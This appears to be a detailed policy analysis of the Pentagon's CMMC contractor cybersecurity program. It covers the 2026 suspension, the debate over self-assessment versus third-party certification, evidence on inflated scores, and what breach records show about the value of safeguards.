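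On 3 September 2026, John Tenaglia, the head of DoD's contracting policy, issued a new version of the class deviation that governs these clauses. The July version (Tenaglia, 2026) had already incorporated the memo suspending Phase 2, and it was to stay in force until DoD rescinded it or wrote it into the regulations. *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (Washington Technology, 2026) overstates the change when it presents the September version as a move from a policy to a binding rule that would be harder to reverse. If the September version works the same way as the July one, DoD could end the suspension with another memo.

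DoD had set the program's four phases in a regulation but suspended the program by memo. Two lawyers argued in *Rulemaking by Memo* that, under recent case law, the suspension might not survive in court (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026).

### What DoD asked industry

A new CMMC Reform Task Force had 60 days, until 11 September, to review the program. Its members came from several DoD offices, the SBA and the White House, but Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, declined to name them. In July she told reporters that the task force would get about 15 more days to compile its recommendations, and that she hoped to publish the report soon after.

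DoD asked companies which costs and burdens were worst and which security requirements reduced risk the most. It also asked for views on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). One of the seven questions was about what made self-assessments hard to maintain, verify and report, but none was about how accurate they were. Contractors would be a poor source on accuracy, and DoD already had a better one, since it could compare companies' posted scores with their assessed scores.

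By 9 September, DoD had received more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026), Davies said that more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform. Many respondents would have had to pay for certification, and all of them chose to respond, so this majority is good evidence that the program was unpopular but little evidence of whether self-assessment works.

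In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer rules on which systems need protection. Slower changes might include giving companies credit for work under other security frameworks, allowing different deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. DoD had not approved any of these options or set a new date for certification.

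### The dispute over outside checks

Davies said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", because a CMMC assessment describes one moment while threats keep changing. She also objected that CMMC protects data but does nothing to make production lines resilient to attack, and that it hit small and mid-sized companies "inappropriately hard".

Her first two objections apply equally to self-assessment. A self-assessment done every three years also describes a company's security at only one moment, and it uses the same 110 requirements, which cover data but not production lines. The objections are good reasons to add continuous monitoring or change the standard, but they are not reasons for DoD to trust a contractor's description of itself. Davies acknowledged that assessors were asking how DoD would prove that contractors follow federal policy, and said this was "still something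 that we need to resolve".

Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC from 2019 and later served as DoD's acting chief information officer, thinks the standard is right but badly targeted. In Nextgov's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), she writes that she built the program because self-attestation was failing, and that "unverified promises are not a security strategy". She criticizes DoD for deciding inconsistently what counts as CUI. Two subcontractors doing almost the same work can face very different assessments, so some small firms pay to protect data that isn't CUI while others that hold sensitive data face lighter requirements. She suggests using AI to screen contracts for likely CUI, with a contracting official making the final decision. She also proposes federal loans to help small businesses pay for security.

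Arrington is defending her own program, but the other parties largely agree with her about CUI. Davies's office reported that industry and defense leaders had named DoD's marking of CUI as a main operational problem. The Inspector General's auditors ran into the same problem in 2019 when they chose contractors to visit. Better marking would also ease the shortage of assessors, because fewer companies would need certification.

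EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, asked DoD to make the requirements more flexible so that its members could comply more easily, and to give universities more access to DoD's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, supported the pause because a shortage of assessors was raising prices.

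The Cyber AB makes the most direct case against returning to self-attestation, which it calls a "failed methodology". It argues that DoD can trust contractors' own word, inspect them itself or use private certifiers. In its view, self-attestation has failed even with the threat of fraud suits, and DoD cannot build a large enough force to do the inspections itself. The Cyber AB also says its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed.

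The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It is the only body that accredits CMMC assessors, and it warned DoD that the businesses built around certification could not survive another long pause. But its evidence that self-attestation failed comes mainly from DoD's own record. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had already reached a similar view. It argued that intrusions since 2017 showed that contract requirements backed by self-assessment were "not an effective deterrent".

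But The Cyber AB's three options can be combined. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* proposes keeping independent checks, by private firms or the government, only for the riskiest kinds of CUI and contract. Redspin is an assessment firm, so it was recommending a smaller market for its own services than it had before the suspension, but a larger one than it had afterward.

The Cyber AB also suggested that DoD make certification cheaper by reducing the minimum team from three assessors to two, dropping a months-long background investigation for each assessor, and letting assessors examine only what has changed since the last certificate. With two-person teams, each team would still have to do about 48 assessments a year, or nearly one a week, for the 1,100 assessors to cover 80,000 companies.

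### Assessors chosen and paid by the company

The Cyber AB defended CMMC against the charge of bureaucracy by pointing out that a contractor can find an assessor in an online marketplace and hire it through "a private sector business agreement". The contractor therefore chooses and pays the firm that decides whether it passes, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness could lose business to a more lenient one.

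A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly such an arrangement can go. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator over two years and 473 plants, and randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

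- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Technicians went back to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate emissions. Repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing or adjusting numbers to let their clients pass. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

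Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Leniency is also harder to detect in security assessments than in pollution readings, so the risk for CMMC could be greater. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's, but two honest security assessors may disagree about whether a company's log reviews are adequate.

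CMMC has some protections. The Cyber AB enforces a code of conduct, and assessors must upload their results to a DoD system. DIBCAC assesses the assessment firms' own security, and some candidates have failed. But the Inspector General's 2025 audit of how DoD authorized these firms found that DoD had not made sure they met all the requirements. This weakens one of the main safeguards against improper certification, though it doesn't show that any firm issued a certificate it should have refused. None of The Cyber AB's proposed cost-cutting changes would alter who chooses or pays the assessor.

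About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates from private assessors by August 2026. Some may have passed because they prepared carefully and chose when to be assessed, and others because they found a lenient assessor.

DoD could find out how often assessors are too lenient by repeating some assessments, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If DIBCAC reassessed 100 of the 2,000 certified companies, chosen at random, it could estimate the share that should have failed, to within about ten percentage points. It would have to allow for changes since the first assessment and for ordinary disagreement between assessors. DoD does not appear to have published any such comparison. Without one, nobody outside DoD can say how much more reliable a private certificate is than a contractor's own score. However, an assessor who looks at the network should catch errors as large as LOGZONE's.

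A proposal before Congress could help with both the cost to small firms and the conflict of interest. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* describes a provision for the fiscal 2027 defense bill that would create a $50 million grant program to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for third-party assessments. At DoD's estimate of $31,000 per assessor's fee, that would cover about 1,600 assessments. If contractors used the grants to hire assessors of their choice, the assessors would still depend on them for business. DoD could instead pay assessors directly with the money and assign them to contractors at random, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

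## Why claims and findings differed

Assigning assessors at random would help most if contractors knowingly overstate their security. If they mostly misread the requirements, clearer guidance might correct more scores for less money. DIBCAC tentatively attributed the large score reductions in 2022 to misunderstanding, while government lawyers alleged knowing misconduct in the fraud cases. Both explanations could be true, but of different contractors. The public evidence points to at least six causes, some of which could produce larger errors than others.

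### Six causes

| Cause | Cases it fits | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a requirement | Contractor F's authentication in the 2019 audit | Good, but only for errors of a few points |
| Counting a written policy as implementation | Georgia Tech's model plan, allegedly; possibly MORSECORP's 104 | Moderate, because a policy sometimes is enough |
| Choosing a narrow system boundary | Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab, allegedly | One side's account |
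| Scoring intentions | Possibly LOGZONE | Indirect |
| Letting a score go stale | MORSECORP from July 2022 | Admitted facts |
| Knowing misstatement | MORSECORP from July 2022; Georgia Tech, allegedly | Admitted facts for MORSECORP, allegations for Georgia Tech |

Misreadings are common but usually have little effect on a score. A contractor that applies multifactor authentication only to remote users and administrators, believing that is enough, posts a score three points too high. Even a company that wrongly passed itself on all ten of the requirements DIBCAC most often finds unmet would be off by at most 36 points. The 16 companies in DIBCAC's 2022 comparison were off by an average of nearly 114. An error that large takes at least 23 wrongly passed requirements, and a company that misreads that many doesn't know the standard. Misreadings can also lower a score, for example when a contractor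 deducts points for unvalidated encryption that it doesn't rely on to protect CUI.

Companies can easily confuse a policy with a working measure because the standard requires so much writing. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) describes how The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, worked to meet the 110 requirements itself. It wrote risk assessments to match the wording of the requirements and the keywords assessors look for, and it complains that such documents did little for its security. A company that spends most of its preparation time on documents may start to treat them as the result. MORSECORP may have done this when it posted a score of 104 on the day it finished its security plan.

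Narrow boundaries are harder to detect, even for the government. DIBCAC agrees with the company in advance on which system to examine, so its assessed score can leave out the same machines as the score the company posted. A boundary can also become wrong later. The Cyber AB, which keeps its CUI in a separate environment, warns that adding equipment or a cloud service without strict control can change the boundary unnoticed.

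Scoring intentions means taking credit for measures that exist only in a plan of action. The 2020 rule that introduced posted scores encouraged this mistake, because under it the Department of Defense still accepted such plans as compliance but gave no points for them. The resulting gap between posted and actual scores could be any size. If LOGZONE had plans for all of its unmet requirements and counted each as done, it would have posted 110, the same score it did post.

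But the SPRS entry form makes that mistake harder to excuse, because it also has a field for the date when the company will reach 110. A contractor that enters a future date should realize that it can't claim 110 yet.

A score can become out of date because the network becomes less secure or because the company learns that the score was wrong. The Cyber AB found it hard to keep up weekly log reviews, vulnerability scans and quarterly access reviews after DIBCAC had assessed it. A contractor that stops doing them no longer meets the requirements, but its posted score remains valid for up to three years. MORSECORP learned from a consultant that its score was too high and was slow to post the lower one, but then posted two improvements within a year. If other contractors behave the same way, out-of-date scores will tend to be too high.

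The evidence of knowing misstatement is clearest for MORSECORP, and only for the period after the consultant's report. The government alleged knowing misstatement in LOGZONE's invoices but not in its posted score.

The largest gaps may have arisen because the companies never did a real assessment. That would fit the contractor whose score went from 110 to −203, and those that posted scores without a security plan. The False Claims Act can treat a guessed score as reckless disregard of the truth, even if nobody at the company believed the number was wrong.

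### How far contractors believed their scores

Two companies that sell compliance products or services surveyed contractors in 2026, and their results seem to contradict each other. CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents were confident in their scores, down from 89 percent in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024. Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026) reports that 96 percent were confident.

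| | CyberSheath | Kiteworks |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 2026 | 17–31 July 2026 |
| Respondents | 302 US contractors | 273 companies with DoD business, 38% of them in Europe |
| What they rated | Whether their score is accurate | Whether their score would hold up if reviewed today |
| Answers counted as confident | "Extremely" or "very" | "Very" or "somewhat" |
| Share confident | 65% | 96% |
| Share giving the strongest answers | 65% | 50% |

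Most of the contradiction comes from what each company counted as confident. Kiteworks included people who were only "somewhat" confident, and half of its respondents chose the top answer, "very confident, fully evidence-backed". Its respondents were the less confident group when only the strongest answers are counted, although Kiteworks' top answer also required them to say they had evidence.

Timing may also have mattered. In May, contractors expected mandatory outside certification within six months. Kiteworks began its survey four days after DoD suspended that requirement, when contractors may have felt safer about their scores because nobody was about to check them.

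The respondents also differed, and those in the Kiteworks survey were unusual. Sixty-four percent said they had to meet CMMC Level 3, which GAO describes as a level for critical CUI, with 24 requirements beyond the usual 110. Level 3 was not due to appear in contracts generally until November 2027. When CMMC still had five levels, the Department of Defense expected only 66 of 163,391 small businesses to need the top two, which were meant for threats similar to those Level 3 addresses. Small businesses make up most of the industry, yet only 5 percent of the companies in the survey had fewer than 250 employees. Either Kiteworks reached a rare group of contractors or many respondents were wrong about their obligations. Either way, 96 percent is a poor estimate for contractors in general.

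The fall in confidence that CyberSheath reports is also uncertain. In the surveys Merrill Research ran for CyberSheath, the average self-reported score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026. But other answers changed implausibly fast. In CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025), 73 percent of contractors lacked multifactor authentication and the average compliance budget was nearly $50,000. A year later, 63 percent had adopted it and the average budget was $155,204. A change in the respondents or the questions is a more likely explanation than the industry tripling its spending in a year.

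Thirty percent of the 2025 respondents also said they had completed a Medium or High Assessment. DoD had planned about 310 of these assessments a year, enough to cover roughly 4 percent of the companies that win relevant contracts over five years. Some respondents probably counted assessments by their own consultants.

If the fall in confidence is real, contractors may have learned how much evidence an assessor would want while preparing for certification. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) overstates the data, because the 35 percent who were not "extremely" or "very" confident could include many who thought their scores were probably right.

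Contractors who were confident in their scores were not necessarily claiming good security. Their average score was +51, so the average contractor admitted to gaps worth 59 points, or at least 12 unmet requirements. In 2025, some very low scores pulled the average down to 33, well below the median of 60, and 17% of contractors reported scores below zero.

Kiteworks sometimes blurs this distinction. A company that has met half the requirements and posted a low score has good reason to expect an assessor to agree with that score, but Kiteworks treats it as alarming that 80 percent of its 30 least compliant respondents were confident in their scores. Kiteworks also concludes that under 30 percent of contractors "can prove" their scores, because only 29 percent of the confident respondents had both a current score and a cloud platform authorized under FedRAMP, the government's security program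 for cloud services. Such a platform doesn't prove that a score is right, and Kiteworks recommends buying products much like its own. A more troubling finding is that 40 percent of the confident respondents had no current score in SPRS.

Some answers suggest that the confidence was shallow. Eighty-four percent of the same respondents were concerned about fraud liability for an inaccurate score, so at least 80 percent must have been both confident in their score and worried about liability for it.

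In the 2025 CyberSheath survey, 69 percent of contractors claimed, based on a self-assessment, to comply with DoD's rules, and 73 percent said they lacked multifactor authentication. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42 percent claimed compliance without a measure that the standard requires. Contractors hiding a false claim would be less likely to report the missing measure in the same survey. Many probably saw no contradiction, because they had misread the requirement or counted a plan of action as compliance.

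### Staff who grade their own work

DIBCAC also assesses The Cyber AB against the 110 requirements. The Cyber AB had first assessed itself, and it now admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail". The practice assessment it then paid for and DIBCAC's official assessment that followed were more thorough.

A conflict of interest may explain why claims and findings differed. IT and security staff carry out the self-assessment and report the results to company leaders, who may take every gap as a sign that the staff did their jobs badly. The Cyber AB says its biggest challenge was getting a "proper and unvarnished accounting" of its security.

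This conflict can produce large errors without anyone deciding to deceive DoD. The scored requirements are worth nearly three points each on average. Suppose a company has doubtful evidence for 30 of them, such as a log that someone probably reviews most weeks. If the staff pass all 30 and a strict assessor fails them all, the two scores will differ by about 86 points. Such leniency could account for much of the gap in DIBCAC's group of 16, which is too large for misreadings alone to explain.

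The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, and its experience is a single case. But it sets standards for assessors, so admitting that it assessed itself badly does little for its reputation, which is some reason to believe its account.

Security staff can also have the opposite incentive, since reporting gaps can help them argue for a larger budget. The whistleblowers at Georgia Tech and MORSECORP came from the cybersecurity staff, and Contractor D's administrator readily told the Inspector General's auditors about the company's weaknesses. The people closest to the systems were fairly candid in these cases, but companies may lose some of that candor when a manager who needs the contract decides what to post. An outside assessor is less answerable to that manager, but has a conflict of interest if the company pays the fee.

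### When overstating pays

A simple model shows how much deterrence DoD could expect from occasional checks. Suppose a contractor cares only about money and gains *G* by overstating its score. With probability *p*, DoD checks the score, discovers the error and makes the contractor pay a penalty *F*. Overstating then pays if

*G* > *p* × *F*

so the break-even chance of a check is *G* / *F*. If checks are rarer than that, the contractor expects to come out ahead.

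The Navy had paid LOGZONE $682,193 under the two contracts, according to the company's settlement with the Department of Justice. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, or 74 percent of that amount. Half of the settlement was restitution, and the other half was, in effect, the penalty for the alleged fraud.

The gain depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If an honest score would have lost the company the contract, the gain is the profit on the contract. If it could have kept the contract by doing the security work, the gain is the money it saved by not doing that work. LOGZONE received about $178,000 a year, so saving $50,000 a year, roughly the average compliance budget in the 2025 survey, would equal 28 percent of that amount. These gains are illustrations, since LOGZONE's profit and security spending are not public.

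| Gain from overstating | Share of contract revenue | Break-even chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on a low-margin contract | 5% | 7%, or one in 15 |
| Profit on a better contract | 10% | 13%, or one in 7 |
| $50,000 a year saved on security | 28% | 38%, or more than one in 3 |

The actual chance was much lower. Each year, 39,204 companies won contracts containing DFARS 7012, and the Department of Defense (DoD) planned 200 Medium and 110 High Assessments. Over the three years a posted score lasts, that makes 930 assessments, enough to check about 2.4 percent of the companies if DoD never assessed any of them twice. DoD's *Assessing Contractor Implementation of Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) estimates 11,686 respondents a year under the scoring clauses, which implies a similar number of companies over three years.

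At a 10 percent profit margin, a contractor that overstated its cybersecurity would gain $10 on every $100 of revenue and expect to lose about $1.76 in penalties. DoD would have to check nearly six times as many companies for the expected penalties to equal the gain.

The government could instead raise the penalty. At a 2.4 percent chance of a check, the penalty would have to be about 4.2 times the contract's revenue. The maximum under the False Claims Act for a company like LOGZONE would be about 4.8 times revenue if it had sent a false invoice every month and a court treated everything the Navy paid as a loss. But the Navy did receive logistics services, and the restitution in LOGZONE's settlement was only 37 percent of what the Navy had paid. Georgia Tech settled for less than 3 percent of what it received under its two contracts. A contractor that expected a penalty that small could profit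 from overstating even if DoD were certain to catch it.

The model overstates deterrence in some ways. In it, every check leads to a penalty, but most companies that failed DIBCAC's assessments simply agreed to fix their gaps. DIBCAC also gives notice, so a contractor can correct its score before the assessors arrive, as many did in 2022. Correcting the score makes the company a less obvious target, though it doesn't erase liability for earlier claims.

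The model understates deterrence in other ways. It leaves out whistleblowers, who exposed two of the three contractors whose settlements are described above. DoD may also order a closer assessment when a program or technology is especially critical, so a company working on one faces a higher chance of a check than 2.4 percent, and a company making ordinary brackets faces a lower one.

Contractors have also had more incentive to overstate their scores since November 2025, when CMMC introduced its minimum score. Before that, a contractor had little to gain from falsely reporting a score of 110 unless it thought contracting officers or larger contractors would favor high scores. This is a reason to suspect that many of the inflated scores of 2021 and 2022 resulted more from carelessness than from deliberate overstatement.

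### Why many contractors admit to low scores

A contractor can lose more than the settlement. LOGZONE's agreement with the Department of Justice releases it from civil and administrative claims for money, but does not rule out criminal charges, a ban from federal contracts or liability for individuals. A ban adds little to the modeled loss for a firm with one small contract. A large contractor, however, might risk the profits on fifty other contracts of the same size for the sake of one. At a 10 percent margin, its potential loss rises from 0.74 to 5.74 times that one contract's revenue, and the break-even chance falls to 1.7 percent. The same rate of checking could therefore deter a large contractor but leave a small one better off overstating its security.

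Contractors also respond to the risk they perceive, which may be higher than the actual risk. In the Kiteworks survey, 92 percent said they had reviewed their fraud exposure with lawyers or compliance staff since the suspension. That figure is hard to believe, because the suspension was at most 18 days old, but it suggests that respondents wanted to look careful.

Many contractors admit to low scores, which is the best evidence that something restrains them from inflating their scores. If they all followed the model, nearly all would claim 110. The average in CyberSheath's 2026 survey was 51, far below the minimum of 88. People may be franker in a survey than in a government database, but DIBCAC's group of 16 had posted an average of 56 to DoD at a time when checks were rare. A contractor planning to deceive DoD would have little reason to post a score that low, so lenient grading and ignorance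 of the standard are better explanations for that group than fraud.

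## Whether unmet requirements left contractors easier to breach

A wrong score matters most if the missing safeguards would have kept an intruder out. Auditors and assessors seldom asked whether anyone had broken in, so evidence on breaches must come from other sources.

### What contractors reported

DFARS 7012 requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. From March 2015 through June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. Some were break-ins in which attackers took data, but others were thefts of laptops and phones or accidental disclosures of information.

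GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) has newer figures. The center received over 1,500 mandatory reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021, plus 4,371 voluntary ones about activity below the threshold for mandatory reporting. GAO used a sample of the mandatory reports to estimate what companies had told DoD, with a margin of error of up to eight percentage points:

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown |
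|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attack succeed? | 36% | 9% | 55% |
| Did the incident affect CUI? | 57% | 22% | 21% |

Contractors confirmed about 540 compromises in a little over six years, if 36 percent of 1,500 reported attacks succeeded. The true number among these reports could be as high as about 1,370, because the company didn't know the outcome in more than half of them. Center officials said companies often lack this information within the three days they have to report. Companies also sometimes fail to answer questions afterwards, and GAO estimated that only 11 percent of the reports included a follow-up.

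Reporting seems to have increased. The Inspector General counted 248 incidents, or about six a month. If GAO counted the same kind of report, about 1,250 more arrived over the next 42 months, or about 30 a month. This doesn't show that breaches became five times as common, because DFARS 7012 was spreading to more contracts and more companies may have learned that they had to report.

### Why the count misses intrusions

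These figures leave out intrusions that companies did not notice, did not consider reportable, or considered reportable but did not report.

The clause leaves contractors room to interpret what they must report and when. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. According to GAO, several defense companies found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave. Other companies counted an incident as "discovered" only after an internal review had confirmed it, which could delay a report by weeks. GAO estimated that 51 percent of reports arrived more than four days after discovery and 20 percent more than 20 days after. The Cyber Crime Center cannot enforce the deadline. Enforcement is up to each contracting officer.

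DoD also failed to combine its incident records. Some contractors' networks connect directly to DoD's, and DoD's cybersecurity teams monitor those connections. The teams recorded incidents there in a separate system and did not share them with the Cyber Crime Center, whose officials did not know the records existed.

The Secretary of the Navy ordered the *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) after several large losses of data. The review judged that DoD and the Navy knew of only "a very small subset" of incidents. It gave no estimate of the total, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. It also concluded that relying on suppliers to report their own vulnerabilities and breaches "has demonstrably failed".

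Undercounting makes it risky to compare contractors by the number of incidents they report. Suppose 100 contractors with weak security suffer 20 intrusions and notice five, while 100 with strong security suffer ten and notice eight. The strong group will report more incidents even though it suffered half as many intrusions. This could easily happen because several of the 110 requirements concern logs, and a contractor that never reviews its logs loses points and is also less likely to notice a break-in.

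### The theft of undersea warfare data

Chinese government hackers broke into a Navy contractor's computers in January and February 2018, according to Navy Times' *Report Navy is under cyber siege national secrets leaking from the hull* (2019). The deadline for meeting all 110 requirements had passed weeks earlier. The contractor worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which researches submarines. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) reported that the hackers took 614 gigabytes, including submarine communications data and material on a secretive project called Sea Dragon. The project was meant to produce a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could fire.

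No public account says which safeguards the contractor lacked, or whether it had told the Navy that it complied. The Navy's response gives some hints. On 28 September 2018 James Geurts, the Navy's head of acquisition, ordered tighter security for contractors whose work posed enough risk to a critical program or technology. *DOD Contractor Cybersecurity*, an article by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, describes the order as a response to high-profile hacking of contractors' unclassified networks. Contractors covered by the order had to adopt multifactor authentication at once, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navy Makes Waves By Increasing Cybersecurity Requirements* (2018). They also had to give the government fully implemented security plans to evaluate.

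The standard already required multifactor authentication, so the order suggests that some critical contractors still lacked it nine months after the deadline. The order also went beyond the standard by requiring contractors to encrypt stored data and to let Navy investigators put sensors on their networks when intelligence pointed to a possible vulnerability. The Navy evidently doubted that meeting all 110 requirements would be enough for its most sensitive work.

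The contractor kept the stolen data on an unclassified network despite its "highly sensitive nature", according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018). If the data was too sensitive for such a network, the mistake was storing it there. A company's score wouldn't show that mistake, because it measures how well the company protects a network, not whether the data belongs there.

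Bayer and his colleagues conducted 85 interviews and 31 site visits, but their assignment was to study how the Navy governed cybersecurity, and they did not investigate individual thefts. The case therefore shows how much harm a breach of a contractor can do, but it does not show that an unmet requirement caused this one.

### A year inside a defense company

More is public about an intrusion at an unnamed defense company in 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, began helping the company respond that November. *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022), CISA's joint advisory with the FBI and the National Security Agency, reports that more than one advanced persistent threat group had probably entered the network. At least one had access as early as mid-January 2021, and the intruders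 kept some access until January 2022. They took contract-related documents from the company's shared drives.

CISA could not determine how the intruders first got in. Once inside, they relied heavily on accounts that already existed, including those of an administrator and a former employee, and one that served the company's office machines. The three agencies recommended safeguards to other organizations, many of which the standard already required:

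| Recommended safeguard | Whether NIST SP 800-171 requires it |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication for every user account | Mostly; it covers administrators, and all other users when they connect over a network |
| Prompt software updates | Yes, although the standard sets no number of days |
| Checks on who has accounts and how they use them | Yes, through several requirements on access, inactive accounts and logs |
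| Division of the network according to function | In part; contractors must separate publicly reachable systems from internal ones |
| Regular tests of defenses against known attack techniques | No |

The table does not show what the company had failed to do. CISA did not say whether the company met the standard, and described its longer-term advice as largely general good practice. The former employee's account is the closest to a demonstrated failure, because the standard requires contractors to end the access of people who leave, but the intruders could conceivably have reactivated an account the company had closed.

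Multifactor authentication would probably have made the stolen accounts harder to use from outside, and better monitoring might have ended the intrusion months earlier. The case for patching is weaker because at least one group had been inside since January 2021, before intruders exploited flaws in the company's email server that March. Faster updates could not have kept that group out, though they might have stopped others.

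Contractors often lacked these safeguards. Multifactor authentication, correcting flaws and reviewing logs were among the ten requirements that DIBCAC most often found unmet. The intrusion also shows that even well-resourced attackers will use an ordinary weakness if they find one, so basic measures can hinder them.

### How much each safeguard helps

Measuring how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a breach takes data on many companies, including ones that were not breached, so two intrusions are not enough. DoD had no such measurement when William LaPlante, a senior vice president at MITRE and former head of Air Force acquisition, testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. "Compliance is an input. It is not an output," he said, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Cybersecurity Responsibilities of the Defense Industrial Base* (2020). LaPlante said he could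 measure a radar's performance but did not know how to measure cybersecurity. He also pointed out that nobody had set a target for the standard, such as reducing data loss.

LaPlante still thought the standard did some good by raising "cyber hygiene", and expected better measures within a couple of years, partly because insurers were working on them. Insurers are well placed to do this because they can ask clients about their safeguards and later see which ones file claims. But their data would be an imperfect guide to breaches at defense contractors, because a company may never learn that a foreign government copied its drawings, whereas it knows when criminals have locked its files for ransom and has a reason to file a claim.

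DoD's own networks offer a rough before-and-after comparison. Recorded incidents on them fell 76 percent, from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021, and officials told GAO that DoD had deployed more defenses in that period. Nearly 80 percent of the drop came in the first year. Almost all the incidents involved malicious software, but the rarer cases of unauthorized access to a system also fell, from 75 in 2016 to 13 in 2021.

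This is weak evidence about any particular safeguard. DoD introduced many defenses at once, and attackers may have changed their methods or targets. GAO also found that 91 percent of the records lacked the date the incident was discovered, so a change in what people recorded could account for some of the fall.

DoD could learn more by matching DIBCAC's scores with incident reports, since it holds both. It would need to use assessed rather than posted scores and compare companies of similar size doing similar work. Even then, a link between multifactor authentication and fewer breaches would not prove that the authentication prevented them, because a company that has it probably also employs more security staff and patches faster. Attackers also choose their targets, so a contractor with excellent security and a secret missile program may face more attempts than a poorly secured contractor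 that makes brackets. The better-protected company would also notice more of its intrusions, which would make its safeguards look less useful than they are.

### Compliant and still exposed

Some attacks succeed even against organizations that follow the rules. The malicious SolarWinds code arrived inside an official update, so a contractor that installed updates promptly, as the standard encourages, would have received it sooner than one that didn't. Prompt patching is still good practice because most updates fix vulnerabilities, but a contractor would not have needed a low score to be breached this way.

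LaPlante told the Senate Armed Services Committee that adversaries study published standards to find gaps, and that attackers had harmed even the largest defense contractors. A few months later, DIBCAC found strong security programs at the first big companies it assessed, but nobody has published a comparison showing whether those companies had been breached.

Mike Rounds, the senator who chaired the hearing, worried that a checklist ignores the particular threat and does not help a business decide what to buy first. Bayer and his colleagues described a similar problem inside the Navy, "checklist behavior that values compliance over outcomes". The following year, DoD partly addressed Rounds's concern by weighting the requirements in its scoring method, but it based the weights on its own judgment rather than on breach data.

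Some requirements concern paperwork more than protection, like those behind MORSECORP's documentation-only plans of action. Others, such as testing incident response, do more to limit the damage from a break-in than to prevent one. A ten-point difference between two contractors' scores is therefore poor evidence about which is easier to breach.

These objections undermine a high score much more than a very low one. An accurate score of −170 means a company lacks most of the safeguards DoD considers important, which leaves openings even for attackers of modest skill. The threat to contractors also remains current. GAO reported in 2026 that US intelligence agencies had found foreign states targeting defense companies for sensitive information the year before. Rounds conceded that such espionage "will never be stopped in its entirety" but argued that DoD had to make it more difficult. Basic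 safeguards can make it more difficult even though they can't stop every attack.

### DoD's own systems

DoD did not meet the contractors' standard either. Congress had told it to compare its own systems with the requirements it set for contractors, and GAO's *Defense Cybersecurity* (2022) analyzed the results for about 2,900 systems that handled CUI. As of January 2022, these systems met 78 percent of the 110 requirements. The Navy and Marine Corps met 80 to 89 percent, while the Army, the Air Force, the Defense Health Agency and the remaining organizations met 70 to 79 percent.

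An average of 78 percent leaves about 24 requirements unmet. A contractor with 24 unmet requirements would score between −10 and 86, depending on which ones they were, which is below the minimum of 88 that CMMC later set. GAO observed that if the certification rules had applied to DoD's components, their systems would not have been approved to handle CUI.

Contractors in DIBCAC's High Assessments did better, missing only seven or eight requirements on average, even though assessors asked them for evidence. GAO relied on data that DoD's components had entered in their own tracking tools, and did not verify it because there were too many systems to check. The 78 percent is therefore also in effect self-attested, and DoD's true figure could be lower.

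The standard did not bind DoD, which has a longer list of 266 controls for its own CUI systems. DoD reported meeting 82 percent of those controls, again without full compliance anywhere. It had also rated 13 percent of the systems as less sensitive than federal rules require, and the rating helps determine which controls a system needs. In October 2021 DoD gave its components until 1 March 2022 to meet its requirements for these systems. About a fifth of the systems had not met them by February. Their owners could schedule the remaining work for as late as January 2027 while the systems kept running.

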